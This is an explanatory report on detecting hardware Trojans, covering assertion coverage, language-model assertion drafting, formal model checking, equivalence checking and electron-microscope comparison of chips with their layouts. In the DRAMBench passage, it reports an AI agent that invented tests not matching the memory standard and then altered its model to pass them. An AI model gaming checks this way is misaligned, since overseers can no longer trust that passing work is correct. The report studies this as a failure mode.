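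The three highest-ranked faults all changed an "and" to an "or" in the same line, which controls when the UART updates its data on the bus. They showed that the tests didn't check the bus outside reads, though a verification engineer would normally dismiss them because every read still returned the right data. Fern then built a Trojan that exploited this gap by putting 32 bits of the attacker's choice on the bus during every write. After she added a single check that the data changes only on a reset or when the UART responds to a read, the test suite caught all three faults and the Trojan.

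Mutation testing is slow because the whole test suite may have to run again for each fault, and there is no established way to tell when enough faults have been tried. It also finds only gaps close to the injected faults. Zheng and colleagues conclude that no single coverage measure can establish completeness. All of these measures compare the assertions with the design, but the intended behavior exists only in a document and in people's heads.

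### How a language model drafts assertions

Turning that document into assertions is slow, skilled work, and researchers now use language models for much of it. A typical system retrieves the relevant text, matches the names in it to signals in the design, drafts an assertion, runs a prover on it and revises the draft if the prover rejects it.

Retrieval is necessary partly because the documents and source code can be too long for a model to read at once. *From Language to Logic* (Mashnoor, Kamali and Azar, 2026) describes ProofLoop, a system that splits the RTL into pieces and searches for the ones relevant to the request. The system in *STELLAR* (Rajabi, Yang and Patnaik, 2026) instead retrieves old examples from a library of about 10,000 pieces of RTL, each with an assertion. It searches for similar structure rather than similar names, because two designers can write the same circuit with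 entirely different names. When the researchers renamed 30 percent of the variables, the search by structure found the right match among its top ten results 99 percent of the time, compared with 20 percent for a search based on the text of the code.

Matching names to signals means working out, for instance, that "unit A's request" is `req_a`, and which clock and reset apply to it. One ProofLoop test case was to check that certain registers clear on reset. Some cleared immediately and others at the next clock tick, and a model given only the source code could not tell them apart. ProofLoop made 22 queries to its search tools before writing its first draft. JasperGold, a commercial prover, rejected the notation in that draft and proved all five assertions in the second.

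STELLAR also counts the paths through a piece of RTL (the different combinations of "if" and "else" it can follow) and instructs the model to write exactly one assertion per path. Without that instruction, models tend to handle the first and last cases and skip those in between.

*Automated SVA Generation with LLMs* (Fu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes SVA Generator, which has a narrower task. A person first states the property in a precise English sentence, and the system translates it into a SystemVerilog assertion (SVA). The researchers trained a small open model for this on roughly 72,000 examples that they built from a company's private collection of assertions.

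The most ambitious of these tasks is to draft a complete reference model. DRAMBench, the benchmark that Ernst and colleagues built from their 13 memory models, tests whether an AI agent can read a whole memory standard and produce the Petri net. A program lists all the legal sequences of four commands in the agent's model and in the human one. The score is the number of sequences that appear in both lists, divided by the number that appear in either. Sequences of four commands were long enough to reveal all of the more than 1,000 bugs that the researchers planted in correct models. They conjecture that this holds in general but have not proved it.

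| System | Measure of success | Baseline | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProofLoop | Assertions that the prover proved, across 192 designs | 43.2%, same model without tools | 82.0% |
| STELLAR | Pieces of RTL with an assertion for every path | 49.8%, same model without examples | 99.9% |
| SVA Generator | Drafts equivalent to the original assertion, among those that compiled | 44.6% on the most complex assertions, best general model | 62.1% on the most complex, 96.9% on the simplest |
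| DRAMBench agent | Overlap in legal command sequences | A single prompt, often competitive when given an example | Complete overlap for DDR2 to DDR4 and HBM2; about 20% in one DDR5 attempt |

The percentages are not comparable because each system had a different task and measure of success. The models in these studies are also well behind the best ones of late 2026, so the scores probably understate what is possible now.

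Mashnoor and colleagues report that ProofLoop was much better at fixing compilation errors than errors in meaning. It repaired 59 percent of the drafts that failed to compile, but fully recovered only 20 of the 101 requests where the prover had found a counterexample to a draft (a case in which the assertion is false).

SVA Generator's figure of 62.1 percent leaves out drafts that didn't compile. Only 74.2 percent of its drafts compiled at that level of complexity, so about 46 percent of all its drafts there were correct. The general-purpose models compiled more often at that level, so counting every draft narrows the gap between them and SVA Generator shown in the table. The test was also fairly easy, because a language model had written the English sentences from the assertions under rules that kept the signal names and timing exact. Requirements in real documents are rarely so precise.

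The failed DDR5 attempt contained errors that would be hard to spot by reading. The agent chose the wrong command for closing a row of memory and left out an entire family of read and write commands. It also attached timing rules to the wrong level of the chip's hierarchy, so most of them were inactive and the model would have accepted sequences that broke them. Longer runs sometimes made the model worse when the agent already had a good example to work from, because the agent invented tests that didn't match the standard and then changed the model to pass them.

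Another problem with public benchmarks is that the answers can end up in a model's training data. Ernst writes in a post for Fraunhofer IESE, a German research institute, that DRAMBench's newest standards therefore stay unpublished until newer ones can replace them.

### When a proved assertion is the wrong one

ProofLoop's 82 percent is the share of assertions that the prover proved for the given design. A proved assertion can still be useless, or even specify a Trojan's behavior as correct, as the arbiter example can show.

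| What is wrong | Example | What reveals it |
|---|---|---|
| The assertion is vacuous: its "if" part never happens | If both units hold the bus, it carries zero | A vacuity test |
| The assertion is too weak | A unit that requests the bus gets it within 400 ticks | A deliberately broken design, or comparison with an expert's assertion |
| The assertion repeats the design's own fault | If neither unit holds the bus, it carries the key | A person who compares it with the requirements |

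Vacuity is the easiest of these to detect because the prover only has to check whether the "if" part can ever occur. ProofLoop runs this check after each successful proof.

A weak assertion is true but permits behavior it should rule out. If engineers alter the arbiter so that A has to wait 300 ticks, the original assertion fails, as it should, but the weak one still holds. A prover can check for weakness more exactly by testing whether the draft and an expert's assertion each imply the other. If only the expert's implies the draft, the draft is weaker. Fu and colleagues used this check to classify SVA Generator's mistakes, and found that about 20 percent of its compiled drafts at the highest complexity were unrelated to the original, neither weaker nor stronger. The comparison is useful for grading a system but less helpful on a new design, because an expert who had already written the assertion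 would not need the draft.

An assertion copied from a faulty design passes nearly every automatic check. STELLAR drafts assertions from the RTL, so given the arbiter with the leak, it would count three paths and request three assertions. The third could well state that the idle bus carries the key. That assertion compiles and isn't vacuous, and the prover will prove it. It even does well in mutation testing, because it fails whenever the idle branch is changed, even if the change removes the Trojan. STELLAR's high coverage shows that its assertions describe the design thoroughly, but not that the design is correct.

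Revision can introduce the same error even when the first draft came from the requirements. Suppose a bug makes A wait six ticks for the bus. The prover would reject the assertion with the limit of four and so expose the bug. But a system that treats each rejection as a mistake in the draft may raise the limit to six, and the prover will then accept it. ProofLoop could make this error, since the repairs that Mashnoor and colleagues list include changing an assertion's conditions "to match observed behavior". Such repairs are reasonable on a benchmark where the design is presumed correct, but in a search for Trojans they can hide one that the assertion had detected.

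Zheng and colleagues similarly distinguish systems that draft assertions before the RTL exists from those that draft them after. Drafting from the specification alone keeps the assertions independent of the design, but the model has trouble finding the right signals and timing. They recommend using the RTL to settle such details, but following the specification where the two conflict. An owner who suspects the designers would then let the model look up names in the RTL and correct the syntax of its assertions, but would send every counterexample to a person.

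That person would have many assertions to read. STELLAR generated 184 for a single UART, and about 90 percent of them compiled. Some systems translate each assertion back into English so that a reviewer can compare it with the original sentence, although the translation may not reveal an error in timing. More seriously, a reviewer who reads only the assertions can't tell which ones are missing. All five of the arbiter's assertions are correct, so reading them more carefully would not reveal the leak. The reviewer also needs a list of which signals the specification leaves open and under what conditions, like the list that Fern's method takes as input.

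## Proving that the design meets its specification

Three of the six claims in the chain compare one file with another, so software can settle them before anyone looks at a chip. Engineers mostly use **model checking** to show that the RTL meets its specification. It either proves that an assertion holds in every state the design can reach or produces a counterexample, which is a sequence of inputs that violates the assertion. They use equivalence checking to show that the netlist equals the RTL. Showing that the layout equals the netlist takes the least mathematics. A layout-versus-schematic program identifies the transistors in the drawing, traces the metal between them, and compares the resulting connections with those in the netlist.

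### Checking every state of an arbiter

A circuit's state is the set of values in its registers at one clock tick. *Large Lemma Miners* (Peled, Kroening and colleagues, 2025) discusses an arbiter whose state is only five bits. Two bits record the requests from units A and B, two record which unit has the bus, and the fifth determines which unit goes first when both request the bus at once. If both keep requesting it, the arbiter alternates the bus between them. The assertion to prove is that if B is requesting the bus while A has it, B gets it at the next tick.

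The arbiter's five bits allow 32 states. The most direct way to check it is to start from the states it can be in after a reset, add every state it can move to in one tick, and repeat until no new states appear. This finds 24 states, and the assertion holds in all of them. The other eight are the states in which both units have the bus.

Listing every state soon becomes impossible because each extra bit doubles the number of states. Engineers call this **state explosion**. The general registers of a small 32-bit processor alone hold about a thousand bits, which allows around 10^300 states.

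They get around it with a **SAT solver**, a program that takes a formula made of true-or-false variables and either finds values that make it true or shows that there are none. In *bounded* model checking, the formula encodes the first few ticks after a reset and the condition that the assertion fails at one of them. This finds shallow bugs quickly. Peled and colleagues use a bound of 30 ticks, which would miss the slow counter added to F.

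**Induction** can prove that an assertion holds at every tick with two checks. The assertion must hold after a reset, and if it holds at one tick, it must also hold at the next, whatever the inputs.

The arbiter's assertion fails the second question. The solver finds a state in which both units have the bus and both are requesting it. The arbiter's rules then make each unit give up the bus, so B doesn't have it at the next tick. This is a *counterexample to induction*. The arbiter can never enter that state, so it isn't a bug, but the second question doesn't exclude unreachable states. The proof needs a lemma, or helper fact: the two units never have the bus at the same time. A fact that passes both questions by itself, as this lemma does, is an **inductive invariant**. Once the solver can assume the lemma, the original assertion passes too.

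Induction can also expose the counter Trojan without waiting for the counter to run out, as a test would have to. If an engineer asserts that the output always equals F, the solver can start the inductive step from a state in which the counter is one tick from the end. The proof fails immediately, and no lemma can repair it, because the circuit really can reach that state. The counterexample points the engineer to the counter. Many designs without Trojans also fail induction at first, though, so a failure shows where to look but doesn't prove that there is a Trojan.

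### Finding the missing lemma

Modern model checkers search for lemmas automatically, most often with IC3, an algorithm also called property-directed reachability. It takes a state that would lead to a violation, shows that the design can't reach it within a certain number of ticks, and generalises the result into a rule that excludes many similar states. It stops when the rules it has collected form an inductive invariant.

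In the standard version, each rule is a statement about individual bits, such as "this bit is 0 or that bit is 1". Some simple facts become extremely long in this form. *CIll* (Su, Bu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a circuit that adds three numbers, a, b and c, in two ways. One half adds a and b, then c, while the other adds a and c, then b. The two totals always agree, which can be proved with a one-line lemma that the values held in the first half have the same sum as those held in the second. The same lemma written as rules about bits grows exponentially with the width of the numbers, because every bit of a sum depends on the carries from all the bits below it.

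Even a tiny design can be too hard for the best tools for this reason. Hu, Miao and colleagues constructed one with four 16-bit registers in two pairs (*Enhancing Word-Level Property Directed Reachability with LLM-Driven Semantic Guidance*, 2026). Both registers in a pair start with the same value, and the second registers of the two pairs then count upwards together, so the difference within each pair is always the same. The assertion is that one particular set of values, in which the two differences are unequal, never occurs. Four model checkers each failed to prove it within an hour, at every width from 16 to 20 bits. Su and colleagues report that 46 problems in the 2025 hardware model checking competition were not solved by any entrant.

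### Joining two circuits

Equivalence checking is a simpler problem because a second circuit serves as the specification. For example, the reference could be F = not((A and B) or (C and D)). Instead of using the single a22oi cell, a synthesis program might build this function from two NAND gates, each of which is off only when both its inputs are on, and an AND gate that combines their outputs into G.

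The checker gives both circuits the same four inputs and joins their outputs with an XOR gate, which is on exactly when its two inputs differ. Engineers call the combined circuit a **miter**. The checker then asks a SAT solver for an input that makes the XOR gate's output 1. The solver sees these equations, where ∧ means "and", ∨ means "or", ¬ means "not" and ⊕ means XOR:

- p = A ∧ B, q = C ∧ D, F = ¬(p ∨ q)
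- r = ¬(A ∧ B), s = ¬(C ∧ D), G = r ∧ s
- F ⊕ G = 1

If F is 1 and G is 0, then p and q are both 0. But then r and s are both 1, so G is 1, a contradiction. If F is 0 and G is 1, then r and s are both 1. But then p and q are both 0, so F is 1, another contradiction. F and G can't differ in any other way, so the circuits agree on all sixteen inputs. The proof took two cases rather than sixteen, and savings like this make the method useful on circuits with too many inputs to list.

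Now replace the first NAND gate with an AND gate:

| A and B both on? | C and D both on? | Number of inputs | F | Altered G |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 9 | 1 | 0 |
| Yes | No | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| No | Yes | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Yes | Yes | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The two circuits' outputs differ on 12 of the 16 possible inputs. The solver needs to return only one of those 12, such as the input with every bit off, and an engineer can confirm the difference by simulating both circuits on that input.

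### How the method reaches large circuits

A solver would make little progress on a miter with millions of gates if it treated the miter as a single problem, so checkers first look for matching points inside the two circuits. *Datapath Combinational Equivalence Checking With Hybrid Sweeping Engines and Parallelization* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes how the checker applies random inputs and notes which internal signals behave alike. The checker then proves these matches one at a time, from the inputs towards the outputs, and merges each proven pair. In the small example, r is always the opposite of p, and s is always the opposite of q. Once the checker has proved this, it only has to compare the last gate of each circuit.

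The checker can split the problem at the registers. If every register in the RTL has a counterpart in the netlist, the checker can treat register outputs as extra inputs and register inputs as extra outputs. It then has many small problems to solve instead of one enormous one, each covering only the memoryless logic between two sets of registers. The registers must be paired correctly, as must the circuit's external connections. *EquivFusion* (2026), a tool that compares designs at several levels from algorithms to netlists, pairs the external connections by name and stops with an error if their number, names or types disagree.

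Synthesis programs rewrite logic to make it smaller or faster, which can remove the points where the two circuits match. *Miter-Aware LUT Mapping* (Zhu, Shi and colleagues, 2026) regroups the gates in both circuits so that corresponding parts match again before the solver starts. With a one-hour limit, this raised the number of problems the solver CaDiCaL could solve from 1,530 to 1,723. For another solver, Kissat, the method added only two solved problems, but the average score (the time taken, with a penalty for failures) fell from 494 to 42 seconds.

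### Multipliers and moved registers

Arithmetic circuits remain difficult to verify because they contain so many XOR gates. If a solver sets one input of an AND gate to 0, the output must be 0, but the output of an XOR gate is undetermined until both inputs are set. In a long chain of XOR gates, the solver may have to set nearly every input before it can detect a wrong choice.

Chen and colleagues report that modern SAT solvers could not prove in 12 hours that the middle output bits of two 16-bit multipliers agree. Exact simulation, which in effect works through every input combination at once, took four minutes. But its memory use doubles with every added input, so it cannot replace SAT. In one industrial circuit, a SAT solver could not resolve a pair of internal points within an hour, while exact simulation needed 13 seconds. The logic for that pair had 1,097 gates and 30 inputs. Exact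 simulation failed on another pair, with 4,280 gates and 96 inputs, but the SAT solver took less than a hundredth of a second, so the number of gates is evidently a poor guide to difficulty.

One checker picks a method for each pair based on the number of XOR gates in that pair. It proved 23 more of the researchers' 50 industrial circuits than a leading open-source tool did, and was more than 100 times faster on 30 percent of them.

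Moving registers causes a different problem, as Su and colleagues' circuit for adding three numbers shows. Its two halves give the same total at the same tick, but no register in the middle of one half matches any register in the middle of the other. The checker can't cut the circuit at those registers, so it has to solve the whole comparison as a model checking problem, including the search for a lemma. An owner who wants quick equivalence checks might therefore forbid register moves during synthesis and accept a somewhat slower or larger chip.

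### Checking arithmetic with algebra

Symbolic algebra avoids much of the trouble with XOR gates by treating each wire as a number that is either 0 or 1. For inputs a and b, an AND gate computes ab, an OR gate a + b − ab, and an XOR gate a + b − 2ab. A half adder, which adds two bits, has a sum output s from an XOR gate and a carry output c from an AND gate. Its specification is that 2c + s = a + b. Substituting the gates gives

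2ab + (a + b − 2ab) − (a + b) = 0

so the circuit is correct. If someone had replaced the AND gate with an OR gate, the remainder would be 2a + 2b − 4ab, which is zero only when a and b are equal. A remainder that isn't zero reveals a bug or a Trojan.

For a whole multiplier, the tool starts with the specification and substitutes one gate at a time, from the outputs back to the inputs. If the circuit is correct, everything cancels in the end, but the formula can become enormous along the way. Li, Li and Xu (2026), in *Arisca*, describe several ways to keep it small. One uses the fact that the two outputs of a half adder are never both 1, so any term that contains their product is zero and the tool can delete it early. The tool must first find the half adders in a netlist where synthesis has broken up the original structure. In a set of benchmark circuits, Arisca recovered on average 1,125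 half adders and 2,343 full adders (which add three bits).

Most earlier tools handled only plain multipliers. With Arisca, an engineer can write a specification such as `[4] * [3] + [7]`, meaning a 4-bit number times a 3-bit number plus a 7-bit number. This covers multiply-accumulate units, the circuits that do most of the arithmetic in an AI chip, but not the control logic that selects their inputs.

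Cryptographic circuits use a different kind of arithmetic, and the method has worked on large circuits of this kind for more than a decade. Guo, Dutta and colleagues report in *Pre-Silicon Security Verification and Validation* that multipliers up to 163 bits wide were checked in a few hours. Theorem-proving methods have also done well on ordinary multipliers, but Li and colleagues say these methods rely on the design's original division into blocks and so don't work on a completely flattened netlist.

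### Proofs supplied by the vendor

A buyer of a ready-made block may lack the time or skill to prove anything about it, so in **proof-carrying hardware** the vendor writes the proofs. In Guo and colleagues' version, the buyer sends the vendor a list of security properties along with the functional specification. The vendor writes the RTL, translates it into the language of Coq, a program that checks mathematical proofs, and proves the properties there. The buyer receives both the RTL and the proofs, repeats the translation, and runs the checker. This saves the buyer only the labor of proving and doesn't hide the design, as the zero-knowledge scheme for buying a secret netlist does.

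The most developed properties concern secrecy. Every signal carries a label showing whether it depends on secret data, and the proof shows that no secret signal reaches an output. Researchers have applied this method to circuits for the ciphers DES and AES.

Such a property would have caught the arbiter that puts an encryption key on the idle bus. The proof that no secret reaches the bus would have failed, even if nobody had thought about what the bus should carry when idle. Someone would still have had to label the key as secret and decide which outputs may legitimately depend on it, since a cipher's output is supposed to.

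The same approach has also found a security problem in chips that nobody has tampered with. *Scan chains* link a chip's registers together so that test equipment can read them. Designers add these chains to the netlist, so checks on the RTL rarely cover them. Guo and colleagues report a formal proof that a circuit with a scan chain can leak secret data.

### Searching for Trojans without a reference

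Some formal searches need neither a list of properties nor a trusted copy of the design. The early ones looked for circuitry that tests never exercised. Guo and colleagues describe one such search on a serial port controller, which found between 67.7 and 100 percent of the suspicious signals. But they also cite Trojans that other researchers built with less rare triggers to defeat a method based on unused circuitry.

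A search that compares a design with itself doesn't depend on rarity. It suits accelerators, which are circuits that take in a job, compute, and return a result, as long as they are meant to keep nothing from one job to the next. The checker joins two copies of the accelerator in a miter and gives them the same job, but lets their registers start with different values left over from earlier jobs. If the results can ever differ, earlier work is affecting the current job. A counter that fires after a trillion ticks can have this effect, because it keeps its count between jobs. Like Fern's test for the idle bus, this search looks for an influence that shouldn't exist.

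The comparison misses a Trojan whose trigger is in the job itself, because the Trojan would fire in both copies and give the same wrong answer. It also can't be applied directly to a processor, because a processor is supposed to remember what it did before. For an AI accelerator, an engineer would have to treat the model's stored weights as part of the job and decide which other memory should be allowed to affect the result. The solver would then have to handle two copies of the accelerator's arithmetic, but matching points would be easy to find because the copies are identical.

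### What AI adds to the search for a proof

Language models are good at proposing the lemmas that IC3 struggles to assemble bit by bit. Given the RTL for Hu and colleagues' four registers, a language model can recognize that two counters advance together and suggest that their differences are equal. The researchers built this into a model checker, which checks each suggestion and discards it if it doesn't hold. Their strongest configuration solved 28 of 33 arithmetic benchmarks. The same model checker without AI solved 13, and another well-known one solved 11.

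Su and colleagues tried the idea on three small open-source RISC-V processors. For each instruction, a standard set of checks compares the processor's behavior with the official definition. Given five hours per problem, three existing methods left 76 of 222 checks unproved. In the new system, GPT-5.2 reads the RTL and the latest counterexample to induction and writes new helper assertions. The tools first look for a short input sequence that violates these assertions, then try to complete the proof. They send any new counterexample back to the model.

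This approach proved all 43 remaining checks on two of the processors, though one took about six hours, which exceeded the time limit. The model wrote 44 helper assertions for a single branch instruction. Helpers could also be reused. Proving an instruction that adds a constant took about two hours from scratch, but 20 minutes when the model started from the helpers for ordinary addition.

On the third processor, the system proved none of the 33 remaining checks. That processor works on one bit at a time, so an addition takes around 32 ticks, and the shortest sequence that exposes a wrong helper can be close to 100 ticks long. The successful proofs also don't cover real multiplication and division, which the standard checks replace with simpler operations. When the researchers restored the real operations, the system ran out of time. These processors have between 1,300 and 3,200 lines of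 source code, so they are much smaller than a complete commercial chip.

Peled and colleagues tested six models on 109 tasks, and at least one of them supplied a working set of lemmas for 98. The best single model, Claude Opus 4.7, solved 94. The comparison with established tools is more mixed, as some of the run times show:

| Design | Best result with AI lemmas | rIC3 (open source) | JasperGold | VC Formal |
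|---|---|---|---|---|
| A counter program turned into a circuit | 29 s | over 1 hour | over 1 hour | over 1 hour |
| Two queue designs that should be equivalent | 195 s | 0.15 s | over 1 hour | over 1 hour |
| A small content-addressed memory | 23 s | 0.03 s | 187 s | over 1 hour |
| A medium-sized arbiter | over 1 hour | 2.6 s | 5 s | 2 s |

An engineer would reasonably run all of them at once and take the first proof. The AI method also needs readable RTL. Peled and colleagues could not use most public benchmarks because those exist only as netlists. This limitation matters for anyone working with a circuit recovered from a chip without its original names.

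Models can also divide a proof into parts. Zheng and colleagues describe a system that splits a design into modules and has a model propose invariants for each module and rules for how the modules interact. Formal tools check each part of the proof separately before combining the parts. Another system, Saarthi, coordinates several AI agents through the verification process, from reading the specification to closing the last gaps in coverage, but it completes only about 40 percent of the work without human help.

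The more direct use of AI in equivalence checking so far is writing better solvers. In *The Case for Automated Hyperspecialization*, Green, Le Goues and Brown (2026) had GPT-5.6 Sol write solvers from scratch for 189 families of problems. Each took an hour and a half and cost $37 on average. The best solver for each family was on average five times faster than the best of four recent competition winners, including the time to check its answers. A general solver assembled from more than a hundred prototypes won the SAT track of the 2026 SAT Competition, although a different solver won overall. On circuit equivalence problems from OpenTitan, a solver specialised in this way also beat the solver that engineers normally use.

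A model that only predicts whether two pieces of RTL are equivalent can't replace an equivalence check. Zheng and colleagues cite one that is right 68 percent of the time. Such a model might help engineers decide what to check first.

### What carries over from mathematics

AI systems now solve some of the most famous open problems in mathematics with computer-checked proofs. In September 2026, Live Science reported that about 10,000 OpenAI agents had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow, in 88 hours. In December, GeekRadar reported that an OpenAI model had disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, with the main result proved in Lean, a proof assistant similar to Coq.

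The same division of labor suits circuits, with the AI searching for as long as necessary and a checker accepting or rejecting the result. It could revive proof-carrying hardware, whose main drawback, according to Guo and colleagues, was that large proofs took people too much time and effort. Most of the hardware systems that Zheng and colleagues review instead pass AI suggestions to model checkers and SAT solvers, so it is not yet clear how well the new mathematical ability transfers to proofs about whole chips.

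Proving a theorem about a chip is likely to be difficult in a different way from proving a famous conjecture. A conjecture of that kind usually takes a few lines to state, and mathematicians agree on what those lines mean. The statement of a theorem about a chip includes the entire design and a specification that may be wrong. The proof may need no deep idea, only thousands of routine cases that all have to be right. AI seems well suited to working through that many cases, but it can't find a proof, however long it searches, if the design contains a bug or Trojan that violates the property. If a long search fails, the owner still doesn't know whether the design is faulty or the search was too short.

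### Why the prover need not be trusted

An owner can use a proof from an untrusted AI because checking a proof is much easier than finding one. If a solver reports that two circuits differ, it supplies an input on which they differ, and anyone can confirm this by simulating both circuits. If it reports that no such input exists, it can write out its reasoning as a long list of small steps, and a much simpler program can check that each step follows from the earlier ones. Researchers have formally verified some of these checkers, so an owner who uses one can accept a checked proof even if the AI-written solver is too large and complex to understand.

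An inductive invariant is a certificate of the same kind. Once the AI has proposed it, the two questions of induction are ordinary SAT problems, and a solver can write out a proof for each. A wrong lemma only wastes time. In Peled and colleagues' experiments, about a fifth of the lemmas from Claude Opus 4.7 were false within 30 ticks or unreadable to the tool. A false lemma can pass that test, but it will still fail induction. For example, if an AI proposed that the counter in F never reaches its final value, the lemma would hold for the first 30 ticks but fail the second question of induction.

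Green and colleagues saw the arrangement work in practice. When they ran the AI-written solvers on families of problems the solvers were not designed for, the checkers rejected answers from seven combinations of solver and family. In one case the solver was wrong because it lost minus signs that fell at the edge of a 64-kilobyte block of input. In the other six the answers were correct, and the fault was in a program that prepares proofs for the verified checker. A fault there can block a good proof but shouldn't let a bad one through, since the verified checker still examines every step.

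Checking the proofs takes time. The specialised solvers were five times faster than the competition winners with checking and 12 times faster without it. For one family, they were 917 times faster without checking but slower than the winners with it. Green and colleagues also note that many real systems accept the solver's answer without a proof. An owner who commissions an equivalence check therefore has to request the proofs as well as the result.

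The checker establishes only that a particular formula has no solution. A separate program translated the RTL into that formula, and if it made a mistake or someone tampered with it, the proof applies to a different circuit. Running a second translator from another supplier helps. Reading the assumptions also helps, because a single `assume` statement can exclude awkward inputs from the proof. Su and colleagues forbid their AI from adding `assume` statements or editing the design, and count any attempt as a failure.

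The owner must also trust the specification, the pairing of registers, and the treatment of values the designer left open. Someone has to confirm that the layout in the last check has the same hash as the one sent to the foundry.

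## Photographing the chip and comparing it with its layout

An owner can use proofs to check a chip's design only down to the layout file. The most direct way to check the silicon against that file is to take one chip apart, photograph its transistors with a scanning electron microscope (SEM) and compare the pictures with the layout.

### Reaching the transistors

The transistors lie beneath all the metal wiring, so an analyst who wants to see everything has to remove the layers one at a time from the top. *SoK* (Karadağ, Klix and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 187 papers on reverse engineering hardware, describes the process. The analyst dissolves the plastic package in acid, often cuts through one sample to learn each layer's material and thickness, then strips the layers of another by polishing, chemical etching or an ion beam. The analyst has to keep the surface flat and stop before damaging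 the next layer.

Checking only the standard cells takes much less work, because an analyst can reach them from underneath without touching the wiring. Puschner, Moos and colleagues did this in *Red Team vs. Blue Team*, a 2023 experiment that is still the public baseline. They cut into the back of each chip with a computer-controlled milling machine, etched the silicon with choline hydroxide, and imaged the exposed underside with the microscope.

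A scanning electron microscope (SEM) sweeps a beam of electrons across a surface and records the electrons that come back. Dense material scatters more of them back, so the metal vias appear as bright round spots. The grey areas around them are trenches of insulating material between the transistors. Each type of cell has its own pattern of bright spots and grey shapes.

The pictures don't show the metal layers on the other side of the chip. If an attacker left every cell alone and only rerouted a wire in those layers, this inspection would miss the change. The inspection checks that the right cells are in the right places, which is only part of the claim that the silicon matches the layout.

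### From photographs to labelled cells

At this magnification each picture covers only a tiny part of the chip, so the team took several thousand pictures in a grid, with neighbours overlapping by 10 percent. Stitching software finds the shift at which two overlapping strips match. It can then adjust the positions of many pictures together so that small errors don't accumulate across the chip.

The layout file lists a label and a rectangle for every cell. Placing those rectangles on the stitched picture was one of the harder steps. Pictures taken from the back are mirrored, so the analyst has to flip and rotate the coordinates first. The analyst then marks the four corners of the circuit in the picture, and the software fits the layout to them. Stitching errors had made the rectangular circuit slightly trapezoidal, so the team had to use a perspective transformation instead of just shifting,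 scaling and rotating the layout. Some rectangles still sat beside their cells. According to the instructions for emsec's *ChipSuite*, the software the team released, the analyst should check every fifth tile, write down how far off the rectangles are, and let the program interpolate between those corrections.

The program can now cut out each cell and check it against its label. The check depends on whether the cell is labeled as filler or logic.

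Filler cells occupy the gaps between logic cells and contain almost nothing, which makes them a convenient place to add a gate. They have hardly any vias, which show up as bright spots in the picture. The program reduces the noise in the picture and searches for bright spots the size of a via. If it finds several where the layout file lists a filler cell, it flags the cell.

The program checks logic cells with **template matching**, which measures how closely two pictures agree. If the layout lists an a22oi cell, the one that computes F, the picture of that spot should match a picture of another a22oi on the chip. If cells of different types look too similar, the program can reduce each picture to its vias and compare those.

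Since the template comes from the chip itself, the inspector doesn't need the foundry's confidential drawings of the cells. The team's published layouts contain only outlines and anonymised labels. But a foundry could alter every a22oi cell on the chip in the same way, and the pictures would still match each other. An owner worried about that has to compare the templates with trusted drawings from the cell library.

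### Forty changes among 3.4 million cells

According to IACR (2022), an association of cryptographers, the study's abstract described a "glaring lack" of public case studies that covered the whole process and released the data when it first appeared in December 2022. The team had an unusual opportunity to supply one because Thorben Moos had designed several chips during his doctorate at Ruhr University Bochum, so the researchers had both the chips and their layouts.

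The researchers could not add Trojans to finished silicon, so Moos altered the design files instead. If a file lists a NOR gate where the chip has a NAND gate, an inspector sees the same mismatch as if the foundry had swapped the gates. Moos acted as the "red team", and the "blue team" had to find the changes without knowing what or where they were.

Each of the four files contained ten changes at random positions. According to the record of the published data, *Back-Side SEM Images and Respective Modified GDSII Chip Designs*, four of the ten involved filler cells and six involved logic cells. In the filler changes, the file listed a filler cell where the chip had logic, which imitates an added gate. In the logic changes, the file listed a different logic cell of the same size.

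| | 90 nm | 65 nm | 40 nm | 28 nm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cells | 453,850 | 571,060 | 917,819 | 1,467,851 |
| Area examined | 2.09 mm² | 1.85 mm² | 1.05 mm² | 0.96 mm² |
| Added cells found | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
| False alarms, added cells | 0 | 0 | 4 | 17 |
| Replaced cells found | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 3 of 6 |
| False alarms, replaced cells | 136 | 6 | 11 | 343 |
| Hours at the microscope | 34 | 23 | 53 | 36 |
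| Hours of computing | 2 | 3 | 5 | 4 |

The blue team found 37 of the 40 changes, and the three it missed were all replaced cells on the 28-nanometre chip. It also raised 517 false alarms, roughly one for every 6,600 cells. Real changes were far rarer than that, so only about one alarm in 15 was genuine overall, and one in 52 on the 28-nanometre chip.

Puschner and colleagues attribute many of the false alarms (161) to dust or debris. Ruhr University Bochum's *Detecting manipulations in microchips* adds that on the smallest chip a single speck or hair can hide a whole row of cells. The researchers suggested working in a clean room with a microscope made for photographing chips.

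Imaging took between 12 and 50 hours per square millimetre, not counting preparing the sample or tuning the software. The computing takes little time by comparison and runs on a laptop.

These results are encouraging, but the samples are small. Finding 18 of 18 replaced cells on the three older chips is statistically compatible with a true detection rate as low as 81 percent, and finding three of six on the newest is compatible with any rate from 12 to 88 percent. A more serious limitation is that Moos picked the changes at random, whereas a real attacker would look for the pair of cells hardest to tell apart.

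### Opposite functions, identical pictures

Dorschel and colleagues took up that second problem in 2026, using the same pictures. Their group, from the Max Planck Institute for Security and Privacy, Ruhr University Bochum and the University of Louvain, includes three people from the original study. They wanted to know whether the misses at 28 nanometres came from poor pictures, which more money could fix, or from the cells themselves.

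To separate the two, the researchers needed a clean description of each cell type that didn't depend on any one noisy picture, so they reduced every cell to the positions of its vias. On the three older chips, a simple brightness threshold was enough to find the vias. The 28-nanometre pictures were too noisy for that, so the researchers gradually lowered the threshold and tracked the bright regions that appeared. A real via appears early and stays separate for a long time, while a speck of noise soon merges with its surroundings.

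They then took 50 examples of each cell type at random and shifted them until as many vias as possible lined up. They kept only the vias that appeared in a majority of the examples. The result is a *representative*, a map of where the vias in that cell type belong. A person checked every map, and fewer than 10 percent needed correcting.

The similarity of two cell types is the number of via positions they share, divided by the number of positions that occur in either. Two vias share a position if they are closer than half the smallest spacing in that manufacturing process. For example, two versions of an OR gate had 16 positions between them and shared 12, so their score is 12/16 = 0.75. A score of 1 means the patterns are identical. The researchers scored every pair of cells that had the same width, and so would fit in the same slot, but computed different functions.

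| | 90 nm | 65 nm | 40 nm | 28 nm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average similarity | 0.35 | 0.37 | 0.37 | 0.50 |
| Pairs with identical patterns | 1 | 0 | 1 | 5 |
| Cells on the chip that belong to those pairs | 8,298 | 0 | 31 | 9,631 |

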